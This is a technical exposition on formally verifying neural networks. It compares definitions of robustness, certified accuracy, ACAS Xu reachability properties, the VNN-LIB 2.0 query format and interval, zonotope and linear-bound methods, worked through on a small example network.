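where x̂ is the reference input and δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. The third, *strong classification robustness*, requires the probability of the true class to stay above a threshold t throughout the ball.

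The term "local robustness" does not always refer to the same formula. Flinkow and colleagues introduce the standard version as "local robustness" and later note that most verification work uses the classification version. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness by the standard formula, but their Vehicle example of local robustness requires the label to keep the highest score.

N's decision never changes, but the δ required for standard robustness grows without limit as the input interval widens. Moving from 0 to x changes the output by (|x|, x), whose largest entry is |x|, so the required δ under L∞ is 1 on [−1, 1] and 10 on [−10, 10]. The required δ also depends on the output norm. Under L2, the change at x = 1 has length √2, so δ = 1 would not be enough.

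Standard robustness compares each output with the output at the centre, so two inputs in the same ball can have outputs that differ by up to 2δ. N reaches this limit on [−1, 1], where y2 is −1 at one end and 1 at the other. Standard robustness also allows the full change δ however close x is to x̂, whereas an anchored Lipschitz bound limits the change in proportion to the distance from x̂.

The value of δ also depends on whether the outputs are raw scores or probabilities. Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For two classes, the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−margin)). For N, this probability is 62% at x = 0 and 92% at x = −1, so δ is only about 0.30 when measured in probabilities. Casadio and colleagues set δ = 10 for networks whose scores range from −100 to 100.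 If the outputs were probabilities, which can't differ by more than 1, every network would satisfy that specification under L∞.

Strong classification robustness makes sense only for probabilities. At x = 1, N has raw scores of 1.5 and 1, and both exceed 0.52, the threshold in the work from which Casadio and colleagues take this property. With probabilities, a threshold of at least 0.5 guarantees that the true class is predicted, since all the other classes must share less than half. Casadio and colleagues require a threshold above 0.5, which is slightly stricter than necessary because their inequality is already strict. A threshold below 0.5 gives no guarantee, since with t = 0.4, for example, the true class could have a probability of 45% and another class 55%.

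The property exists largely to help with training. The usual training methods need a function with a useful gradient, which argmax lacks because it jumps from one class to another. As a safety requirement, the property can be too strict. If a ten-class network gives the true class 40% and no other class more than 7%, the decision is clear, but the property fails at any threshold high enough to guarantee that the network chooses the true class. N also fails the property at t = 0.7, even though its decision is constant.

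Casadio and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the classification and standard versions with two handwritten sevens, one clear and one ambiguous. In the last column of the table, δ is 0.1, measured on the probabilities.

| Probability of 7 before | after | Decision | Classification robustness | Standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 83% | stays 7 | holds | holds |
| 85% | 45% | becomes 9 | fails | fails |
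| 51% | 91% | stays 7 | holds | fails |
| 51% | 49% | becomes 9 | fails | holds |

The definitions give the same result for the clear image but different results for the ambiguous one. Casadio and colleagues conclude that classification robustness gets both ambiguous cases wrong, because it allows a large, unjustified rise in confidence and treats a tiny change in an image that the network was right to be unsure about as a violation. They recommend avoiding it where possible.

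That advice goes too far for safety specifications. If a sorting machine sends each envelope wherever the winning class says, a rise in the correct class's confidence from 51% to 91% has no effect, but a fall from 51% to 49% sends the envelope to the wrong city. Standard robustness would approve a network that allows this fall. In a system that passes every image below 90% confidence to a person, the rise is the greater danger because it is unjustified and removes the human check. The choice between definitions should depend on which part of the output the rest of the system acts on.

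A system that sends low-confidence predictions to a person may be better served by a variant in *RoMA* (2021), which counts a misclassification only if the network's confidence in the wrong class reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, an input that the network misclassifies with 60% confidence does not violate the property, because a person will review it.

A network that outputs a quantity has no classes to keep constant. If it outputs a steering angle, standard robustness with δ = 1 degree is a natural requirement. An engineer can defend this choice of δ because it has a physical meaning, which δ seldom has for a classifier's scores.

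### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Each of these properties concerns a single region, so to describe a whole classifier, researchers count the test images around which the property holds. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy at a given radius as the probability that the network classifies a random input correctly and assigns the same class throughout the ball of that radius around it. At radius 0, this is ordinary accuracy.

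Computing robust accuracy, even on a finite test set, would require a verifier to settle every case. The usual substitute is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. This is a lower bound. Accuracy under attack, the share on which a particular attack fails to produce an error, gives an upper bound, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports it for that purpose. On the same test set, then,

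certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Some authors call the last of these "robust accuracy" as well, so readers have to check whether a figure comes from a verifier or an attack. Random sampling is weaker than either. Casadio and colleagues dropped it as misleading after more than 98% of randomly sampled inputs passed in a trial.

Certified accuracy leaves out decisions that are robust but that the verifier could not prove robust. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers from the 1,000-second test by Ladner and colleagues, both at L∞ radius 2/255, show how large this omission can be. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy.

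| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. If all the timeouts occurred on correctly classified images, the verifier found counterexamples for 10.9% of the images with the first network and 10.8% with the second. On this evidence, the wide network is harder to verify, but we can't tell whether it is more fragile. Reports of certified accuracy should therefore include the share of timeouts.

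The reported percentage also depends on which images are counted. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly, and a verifier proves that its decision is stable around 60 of those and around 10 of the misclassified ones. Its certified accuracy is 60%. Leaving out the misclassified images gives 75%, and using predicted labels instead of true ones gives 70%. Success rates on several competition benchmarks are different again, because the organisers removed images that were easy to verify or attack.

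"Certified" can also refer to a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. In randomised smoothing, a classifier takes a vote of a network's predictions on many copies of the input with added random noise, and the certified radius depends on how clearly one class wins. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The L2 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower confidence bound on the winning class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To reach a radius of 0.25, p must be at least 84%. Each bound has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the network inside it.

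Robust accuracy and certified accuracy don't measure how much accuracy on unaltered inputs a network loses by being made robust. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, at L∞ radius 8/255. On unaltered images, the robust networks are on average 29 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network and 17 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. If a system is rarely attacked, this loss of accuracy may be a greater danger than the attacks.

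Both measures also give every change of class the same weight. Flinkow and colleagues give the example of a man in a photograph: mistaking him for a boy is better than mistaking him for a bicycle. When a few confusions are much more dangerous than the rest, an evaluator can report, alongside the overall figure, the number of test images for which a verifier proves the targeted property against each dangerous class.

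## Stating the allowed outputs as a reachability property

Local robustness restricts only which class the network predicts. Many requirements concern the outputs more directly, such as a steering angle that must stay within 10 degrees or an advisory that must never appear in a given situation. To state these requirements, we need the set of outputs that the network can produce.

The reachable set of f on an input region η is

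Reach(f, η) = {f(x) : x in η}.

For N on [−1, 1], the reachable set consists of the points (|x| + 0.5, x). Plotted with y1 across and y2 up, they form a sideways V, with straight lines from (1.5, −1) to (0.5, 0) and from there to (1.5, 1). The set isn't convex, because the straight line between the two ends of the V leaves it. The midpoint of that line, (1.5, 0), is not an output of N, since y2 = 0 requires x = 0, which gives y1 = 0.5. Many verifiers replace the reachable set with a convex set that contains it, which would include (1.5, 0).

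### One name for three questions

Researchers use "reachability" for three different questions about this set.

| Question | In symbols | Example for N on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: does some input reach B? | Reach(f, η) ∩ B is not empty | B is y1 ≥ 1.4: yes, at x = 1 |
| Containment: do all outputs stay inside Y? | Reach(f, η) ⊆ Y | Y is y1 > y2: yes |
| Equality: are the reachable outputs exactly Y? | Reach(f, η) = Y | Y is y1 > y2: no, N never gives (1.5, 0) |

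A safety claim requires only that every output the network can produce be in the allowed set. Definition 11 in the survey by Huang and colleagues, "verification of output reachability", requires the reachable and allowed sets to be equal, so the network must also produce every allowed output. A safety specification that used this definition would reject N if there were even one harmless output that N never produced. Equality is the right test for other purposes, such as checking that an algorithm has computed a reachable set exactly.

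A "no" to the existence question can also prove a safety claim, if B is the set of forbidden outputs. The usual wording makes this easy to get backwards. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) studies whether some valid input has a valid output. If "valid" has its everyday meaning, a "yes" shows only that the network gets at least one input right. In a safety proof, the "valid" outputs have to be the forbidden ones.

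Papers use different names for these questions. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls the existence question NNREACH and the containment question "verification of interval property", or VIP, although any linear inequalities can define the two sets. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, keeps the latter name, and the survey also uses it for containment in a convex set. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, call containment "reachability", while *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) uses "verification" for the existence question. The survey uses "reachability problem" for a third question, finding the largest or smallest value of one output, such as 1.5 for y1. Some algorithms compute this value using a Lipschitz constant. The safest way to tell which question a paper addresses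 is to look for "some input" or "all inputs" in its definition.

The choice between "some" and "all" also determines which answers have short evidence. Suppose the claim is that y1 ≤ 1.4 for all x in [−1, 1]. Wurm's evidence for a violation lists which units are active and which output inequality fails, here "h1 active, h2 at zero, y1 > 1.4". With the units fixed this way, N is the linear function y1 = x + 0.5, and a linear program quickly finds a violating input above 0.9. When the claim is true, no comparably short evidence is known in general, and a verifier may have to check a great many cases. For ReLU networks, existence is NP-complete and containment is co-NP-complete.

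In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in Katz and colleagues' original proof of NP-completeness. The original proof turns a logical formula into a network and adds a small component meant to force every input close to 0 or 1. But the component's output stays within its permitted range for every input from 0 to 1, so it excludes none of these inputs. With all inputs at 0.5, every formula would appear to be satisfiable. The theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

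### Rules for avoiding a collision

The best-known reachability properties are the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote for the ACAS Xu networks. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input region is a box:

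| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | at least 3.10 radians |
| aircraft's speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The requirement is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

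The box is much narrower than the description. Inside it, the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. A head-on encounter at 5,000 feet is outside the box, although the networks accept distances of up to 60,760 feet. Headings run from −π to π, and both ends mean "exactly opposite", so requiring a heading of at least 3.10 also excludes encounters that deviate slightly to the other side, at headings near −3.12.

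Katz and colleagues checked property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three that cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds. In those cases, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

Property 5 allows only one advisory, "strong right", which must have the lowest score when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The aircraft's speed ranges from 100 to 400 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 400. The property applies only to the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time is left before vertical separation is lost.

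Property 7 requires that neither strong turn has the lowest score when the loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away. It covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and every speed in the networks' range.

These properties have to be used together. A network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy properties 3 and 5 but fail property 7, as well as properties 6 and 10, which require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

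The table gives Reluplex's results from 2017. The times are totals for the cases it settled.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
| 2 | same situation: "clear of conflict" not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
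| 3 | intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | intruder near, on the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
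| 8 | same, after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases in about ten days of computing. For property 5, it split the problem into cases 58,914 times, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout on property 7 to its large input region and to the particular network. Region size also mattered in their robustness tests, where a proof around one reference input took 6 seconds for an L∞ radius of 0.01 and about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

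### The same properties in 2026

The ten properties are still a benchmark in the annual competition. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 benchmark had 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds each, so a verifier had less than six hours in total. The competition runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those the original definitions left out. A counterexample on one of these extra networks counts as a correct answer in the competition but doesn't show that the network is faulty.

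The leading method today is branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeated splitting. A fast, approximate verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the network meets the requirement. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If not, the method splits the problem in two and repeats the check on each part.

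Splitting the input range makes it possible to prove that N satisfies y1 ≤ 2. Bounding the hidden units separately over the whole range gave only y1 ≤ 2.5, so the lower bound on the safety margin, 2 − y1, is −0.5. After a split at x = 0, one of the two hidden units is zero in each half, so y1 is at most 1.5 and the lower bound rises to 0.5. The margin is therefore positive in both halves, which proves the property.

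A verification method can split either the inputs or the states of the ReLUs. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so splitting the input box is practical. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, an example in the 2026 release of MATLAB, does this to check property 6. For an image with thousands of pixels, splitting on ReLUs is usually more promising. Ren and colleagues tested several ReLU splits at once instead of one at a time, which cut average running times by 17% to 30% on 500 image-classification problems.

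Benchmarks such as this one are becoming less able to distinguish good verifiers from poor ones. The proposal for ReluSplitter, another 2026 benchmark, argues that many established problems are now either too easy or too hard. Its program takes existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but more of its ReLUs can switch state within the region. This makes the same property harder to prove.

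Anyone reusing the aircraft properties also has to convert the units, because the competition's networks take rescaled inputs. For distance, MathWorks gives the rule as subtracting 19,791.091 feet and dividing by 60,261. This explains property 1's minimum distance of 55,947.691 feet, which becomes exactly 0.6. The outputs are also rescaled, so property 1's limit of 1,500 becomes about 3.991. Without this conversion, the query would allow scores of up to about 561,000 on the original scale, and almost any network would pass.

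Properties that only compare scores don't have this problem, because the conversion shifts and divides every score by the same amounts. But MathWorks' copies of the networks also multiply the scores by −1, so the highest score determines the choice and every comparison must be reversed.

### Asking for a violation

As with local robustness, the query for a containment property is whether some input in η violates the requirement. The answer "unsatisfiable" proves the property, and "satisfiable" means the verifier has found a counterexample.

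Most of the effort goes into negating the requirement correctly, which swaps "and" with "or". The last row below is from Shriver and colleagues' example of a classifier for clothing pictures.

| Requirement | Negation to assert |
|---|---|
| "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score (property 3) | its score is ≤ the first other score **and** ≤ the second, and so on for all four |
| "strong right" has the lowest score (property 5) | the first other score is lower **or** the second is, and so on for all four |
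| neither strong turn has the lowest score (property 7) | "strong left" is ≤ all others **or** "strong right" is ≤ all others |
| if the network chooses "coat", "pullover" scores at least as high as "sneaker" | the network chooses "coat" **and** "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker" |

Property 3 permits a set of outputs that isn't convex. For example, if "clear of conflict" scores 2, the property allows an output where "weak left" scores 1 and everything else scores 5, and another where "weak right" scores 1 and everything else scores 5. Halfway between these outputs, both weak turns score 3 and "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which the property forbids. The property therefore doesn't fit Wurm's VIP, which requires every linear inequality in a list to hold. Its negation is such a list, so it can be written as a simple existence query. Property 5 permits a convex set, but its negation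 splits into four separate existence queries, all of which must be unsatisfiable for the property to hold.

The input region can also need an "or". In property 6, the intruder's direction is at least 0.7 radians to the left or right of straight ahead, so the input region consists of two boxes. A user can join the boxes with "or" in one query, or run a separate query for each and require "unsatisfiable" from both.

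Forgetting to negate the requirement is a serious mistake because the verifier's output can look like success. If someone asserts y1 > y2 for N without negating it, the verifier returns "satisfiable" and may give x = 0 as an example, which shows only that one input satisfies the requirement. A result of "unsatisfiable" would mean that every input violates it.

A "satisfiable" result doesn't always mean the network has a fault, though. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight satisfiable queries, where the task was to find an input that raises a given score to at least c. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. The best of the other solvers solved three within a limit of four hours.

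### N's robustness as a VNN-LIB 2.0 query

Early verifiers had no common language for such queries. Reluplex's properties were written into its code, so testing another verifier on them meant rewriting them. Shriver and colleagues built a translator for 13 verifiers. It can also append layers to a network that sort its outputs into "violation" and "no violation", so a verifier that accepts only robustness properties can check other kinds. The translator raised the verifiers' coverage of existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

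VNN-LIB is the shared format that the field has since adopted. In version 2.0, a query file begins with a line that gives the version number. For the robustness of N on [−1, 1], the rest is:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input  X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The declaration names the network's input and output and gives their shapes, one number in and two out. Y[0] is y1 and Y[1] is y2. The type "real" lets the verifier treat N as a function on exact real numbers, although a deployed network would use rounded ones. The first two assertions describe the region, and the third is the negation of y1 > y2. Since N is robust, the answer is "unsatisfiable".

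To check the output limit y1 ≤ 2 instead, only the last line changes, to `(assert (> Y[0] 2.0))`.

The version 1.0 query for N in the previous section had the same three conditions but no declaration. By convention, names beginning with X stood for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. Roy and colleagues list four shortcomings of that version:

- It had no formal syntax, so developers wrote tools that accepted incompatible variants of the language.
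- It assumed one network with one input array and one output array. This left out networks that take both an image and data about the image, and properties that need two copies of a network in one query.
- It had no way to state which kind of numbers the verifier should use.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning a rule that determines which mathematical problem a query stands for. Without one, nobody could prove that a verifier was answering the right question.

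VNN-LIB 2.0 supplies the missing rule. A query is satisfiable if some choice of values for the declared inputs makes every assertion true, where the network computes the outputs from those inputs. Roy and colleagues checked the whole definition in Agda, a program that checks proofs. The network itself is stored in a separate file in the ONNX format, which has no formal semantics. VNN-LIB 2.0 relies on the ONNX version in use to define what that file means, so a record of a proof should include both the VNN-LIB and ONNX versions.

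Some requirements relate the output to the particular input, so no fixed set Y can express them directly. In one competition benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its output must stay within a narrow band around a linear function of its inputs. The proposers worked around the limits of version 1.0 by adding connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. The extended network outputs both x and f(x), so a fixed set of allowed pairs can express the requirement.

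In version 2.0, an assertion can mention both input and output variables. For N, the requirement y1 ≥ x + 0.5 becomes `(assert (< Y[0] (+ X[0] 0.5)))`. Published accounts disagree on whether version 1.0 allowed this kind of arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic constraints among the features it lacked, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations.

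The developers announced version 2.0 on vnn-list, a mailing list for the field, on 14 December 2025. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 specification. Tools could handle most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained an unsupported construct. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

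## Enclosing the outputs in intervals and other convex sets

Many verifiers settle for a convex set that contains the reachable set. Huang and colleagues call such a set the interval property of f on η:

Interval(f, η) ⊇ {f(x) : x in η}.

The name "interval property" is misleading, because the set can also be a triangle or a disc. The whole output space also qualifies, so an interval property is informative only if the set is small. The survey says that finding such a set can be trivial and gives [0, 1]ⁿ as an example, where n is the number of inputs. But that is the range of the inputs, and outputs can fall outside [0, 1]. N's first score, for example, reaches 1.5 even when x stays between 0 and 1.

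For N on [−1, 1], three enclosures are worth comparing:

| Enclosure | Set |
|---|---|
| convex hull, the smallest convex set around the outputs | triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1.5, −1) and (1.5, 1) |
| tightest box, from the exact range of each score | [0.5, 1.5] × [−1, 1] |
| box that interval arithmetic returns | [0.5, 2.5] × [−1, 1] |

Finding the exact range of each score requires a complete verifier, which can be slow. Interval arithmetic takes about as long as running the network twice, but the box it produces may be much larger than the tightest one.

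### Interval arithmetic on N

Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper bound through the network in place of each number. Verification papers call this interval bound propagation, or IBP. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, give these rules:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

−[a, b] = [−b, −a]

ReLU([a, b]) = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]

Multiplying an interval by a positive constant multiplies both ends by that constant. A whole affine layer Wv + b is easier to handle using the centre c of the incoming box and its radius r, which is half the box's width along each coordinate. The new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

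| Quantity in N | Computed interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| inputs to the two ReLUs, x and −x | [−1, 1] each | [−1, 1] each |
| h1 and h2 | [0, 1] each | [0, 1] each |
| y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.5 | [0.5, 2.5] | [0.5, 1.5] |
| y2 = h1 − h2 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |

Every interval is exact until the addition h1 + h2, where the rule adds the two upper bounds although h1 and h2 are never both positive. The interval for the score y2 is exact because its extreme values, 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, do occur. The same loss of precision can happen without a ReLU. In Baader and colleagues' example, x − x is always 0 on [0, 1], but the rules give [−1, 1].

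Neither box proves that N predicts class 1, because both contain the point (0.5, 1), where class 2 has the higher score. N never produces this point, since y1 is 0.5 only at x = 0, where y2 is 0. A box lets each score vary independently, so it loses the relationship between them that the decision depends on. Even the tightest box fails here, so a better algorithm for computing boxes would not help.

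### Bounding the margin

The simplest repair is to subtract the scores before bounding them:

y1 − y2 = (h1 + h2 + 0.5) − (h1 − h2) = 2·h2 + 0.5.

The unit h1 cancels. With h2 in [0, 1], the margin lies in [0.5, 2.5], which is its exact range and proves class 1.

A verifier can bound the difference between two class scores directly in any network whose last layer is affine. The difference between scores l and j is (W_l − W_j)h + b_l − b_j, where W_l is the row of weights for class l and h is the vector of hidden values, so the verifier needs one extra row for each rival class. In Anderson and colleagues' small network, with inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [1, 4] for class 0 and [2, 5] for class 1. These intervals overlap, so they don't establish which class scores higher, but subtracting the scores first cancels the shared unit and shows that class 1 leads by exactly 1.

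The order of operations is easy to get wrong in code. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write the bound on the margin as the lower bound of the true class's score minus the upper bound of the other score. For N, this gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the proof fails.

Subtracting the scores before bounding them removes only the looseness that comes from ignoring dependence in the last layer. If an earlier layer adds two units that are never large together, the box is already too wide before the last layer.

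### Splitting the input range

Interval arithmetic allows fewer impossible combinations of values when the input region is smaller. On a piece [a, b] of N's input range with a ≥ 0, h2 = 0 and h1 lies in [a, b], so interval arithmetic gives y1 ≥ a + 0.5 and y2 ≤ b. Class 1 provably wins if a + 0.5 > b, that is, if the piece is narrower than 0.5. For a piece that starts below 0, the bounds are y1 ≥ 0.5 and y2 ≤ max(0, b), so b must be below 0.5. The three pieces [−1, 0.4], [0.4, 0.8] and [0.8, 1] are therefore enough to prove that class 1 wins on all of [−1, 1]. A single split at x = 0, which was enough to prove y1 ≤ 2, is not enough here because [0, 1] is too wide.

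An early verifier, ReluVal, relied on such splits. Wang, Pei and colleagues, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, illustrate splitting with a network that takes an intruder's distance x, from 4 to 6, and its angle of approach y, from 1 to 5. The hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 22], which is too wide to prove that the angle stays within a limit of 20. Halving the range of y gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which prove the limit because neither goes above 20.

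Halving the range of every input of a network with n inputs creates 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for the aircraft networks and a 237-digit number for an MNIST image. ReluVal therefore split the input that most influenced the output. Where the output only rose or only fell as an input increased, ReluVal checked just the two ends of that input's range. Wang and colleagues proved that finitely many splits can bring the computed range as close to the true one as desired.

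At its release, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. In less than four hours, it proved one property that Reluplex had failed to resolve in more than five days. On MNIST, where splitting is much less practical, it proved 39.4% of 5,000 test images robust to changes of up to 5 grey levels.

### Using the convex hull

The triangle around N's outputs is enough to prove that they all give class 1, without splitting. At its corners, the margin y1 − y2 is 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5. A linear function on a triangle is smallest at a corner, so the margin is at least 0.5 throughout.

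Checking a convex requirement on the hull gives the same answer as checking it on the outputs themselves, because every convex set that contains the outputs also contains their hull. The requirement "class l wins" is convex because it is a list of linear inequalities. A requirement that isn't convex, such as a ban on the single output (1.5, 0), can fail on the hull even though the network satisfies it.

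This guarantee applies only to the hull of the final outputs. Most algorithms work layer by layer, and taking a hull at a hidden layer can loosen the output bounds. N's hidden values (h1, h2) lie on two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Their hull is a filled triangle that includes (0.5, 0.5), which N never reaches. Suppose a further layer computed |h1 − 0.5| + |h2 − 0.5|. Its true minimum on [−1, 1] is 0.5, but a verifier using the hull would report 0.

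Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use a two-input example of this kind and prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. For any convex polytope X of inputs and any positive number T, there is a ReLU network for which even the most precise layer-by-layer convex method gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum on X. Handling a fixed number of consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. Either splitting the input region into suitable convex pieces or adding carefully chosen ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged does remove it.

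### Symbolic intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Several methods fall between a plain box and a convex hull, and they differ in how much information they keep about how the units depend on the same input.

*Symbolic intervals* store formulas. In ReluVal's steering example, subtracting the formula x + y from 2x + 3y gives x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the limit of 20 holds without a split. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, ReluVal replaces the formula with plain numbers. On [−1, 1] this happens to both units of N, and the result is no better than interval arithmetic. But splitting once at x = 0 fixes the state of each ReLU on each half. On the right half the formulas are y1 = x + 0.5 and y2 = x, so the margin is exactly 0.5.

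*Zonotopes* and *linear bounds* keep a formula even there. Take a ReLU whose input v lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. It satisfies

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. For N's units, the upper line is (v + 1)/2. A zonotope uses two parallel lines, here v/2 and (v + 1)/2, and represents the gap between them by a new variable that ranges over a fixed interval. Two widely used linear-bound methods, DeepPoly and CROWN, choose the lower slope separately, usually 0 or 1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, 0 and v. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe DeepPoly and CROWN as mathematically identical.

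On N, these choices decide whether the proof succeeds:

| Method on [−1, 1] | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | Lower bound on the margin | Proves class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intervals, scores bounded separately | [0.5, 2.5] | [−1, 1] | −0.5 | no |
| intervals, margin bounded directly | – | – | 0.5 | yes |
| zonotope | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] | −0.5 | no |
| linear bounds, lower slope 0 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | yes |
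| linear bounds, lower slope 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] | −1.5 | no |
| triangle relaxation | [0.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] | 0.5 | yes |

All the methods that keep formulas find the true maximum of y1, because x cancels when they add the upper lines for h1 and h2. But the zonotope and the slope of 1 allow h2 to be negative, which no ReLU output can be, so they give a worse bound on the margin than plain intervals do. Current verifiers treat the slope as a parameter to optimise. On N, the triangle relaxation happens to give the exact convex hull.

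Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, call a unit unstable if the sign of its input is unknown, and describe ReLU layers as the main source of lost precision. This is true for methods that handle affine layers exactly, but plain boxes lose precision in the affine layers, as the example of x − x shows.

Bounds that involve several units at once are tighter still, but slow to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute them only for a few units, which they select with the rules that verifiers use to decide where to split. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks than before, with a 17% lower running time.

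Boxes still have the advantage that checking whether one lies inside another only requires comparing their ends. Das and colleagues use this to reuse proofs. Once a verifier has shown that every point in a box at some hidden layer leads to the right class, any new query whose box at that layer fits inside the first needs no further work. Their method of placing these stored boxes made verification 1.13 times as fast, on average, as the previous way of using them. When different queries leave different units unstable, a stored box wide enough for many queries is usually too wide to verify, so the method sometimes uses none.

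### What interval arithmetic can and cannot prove

The precision of interval arithmetic depends on how a network computes its function. Baader and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function, which falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. For inputs in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives an output range of [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other. This raises the question of whether every function has a network for which interval arithmetic gives precise bounds.

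Their 2019 theorem answers yes, up to any chosen error. Let f be a continuous real-valued function on a compact set Γ of inputs. For every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in Γ,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that interval arithmetic computes. A single network works for all boxes at once. The theorem does not explain how to train it, and finding one may be impractical. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the result to other common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. They also show, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no efficient general construction exists.

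The error δ can be as small as one likes, but for many functions it can't be zero. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that if a ReLU network f gives the same output y on every point of a compact, non-empty set S, then f♯(M) contains y for some box M in the relative interior of the smallest box around S. When f has one input and S has more than one point, M lies strictly between the smallest and largest points of S.

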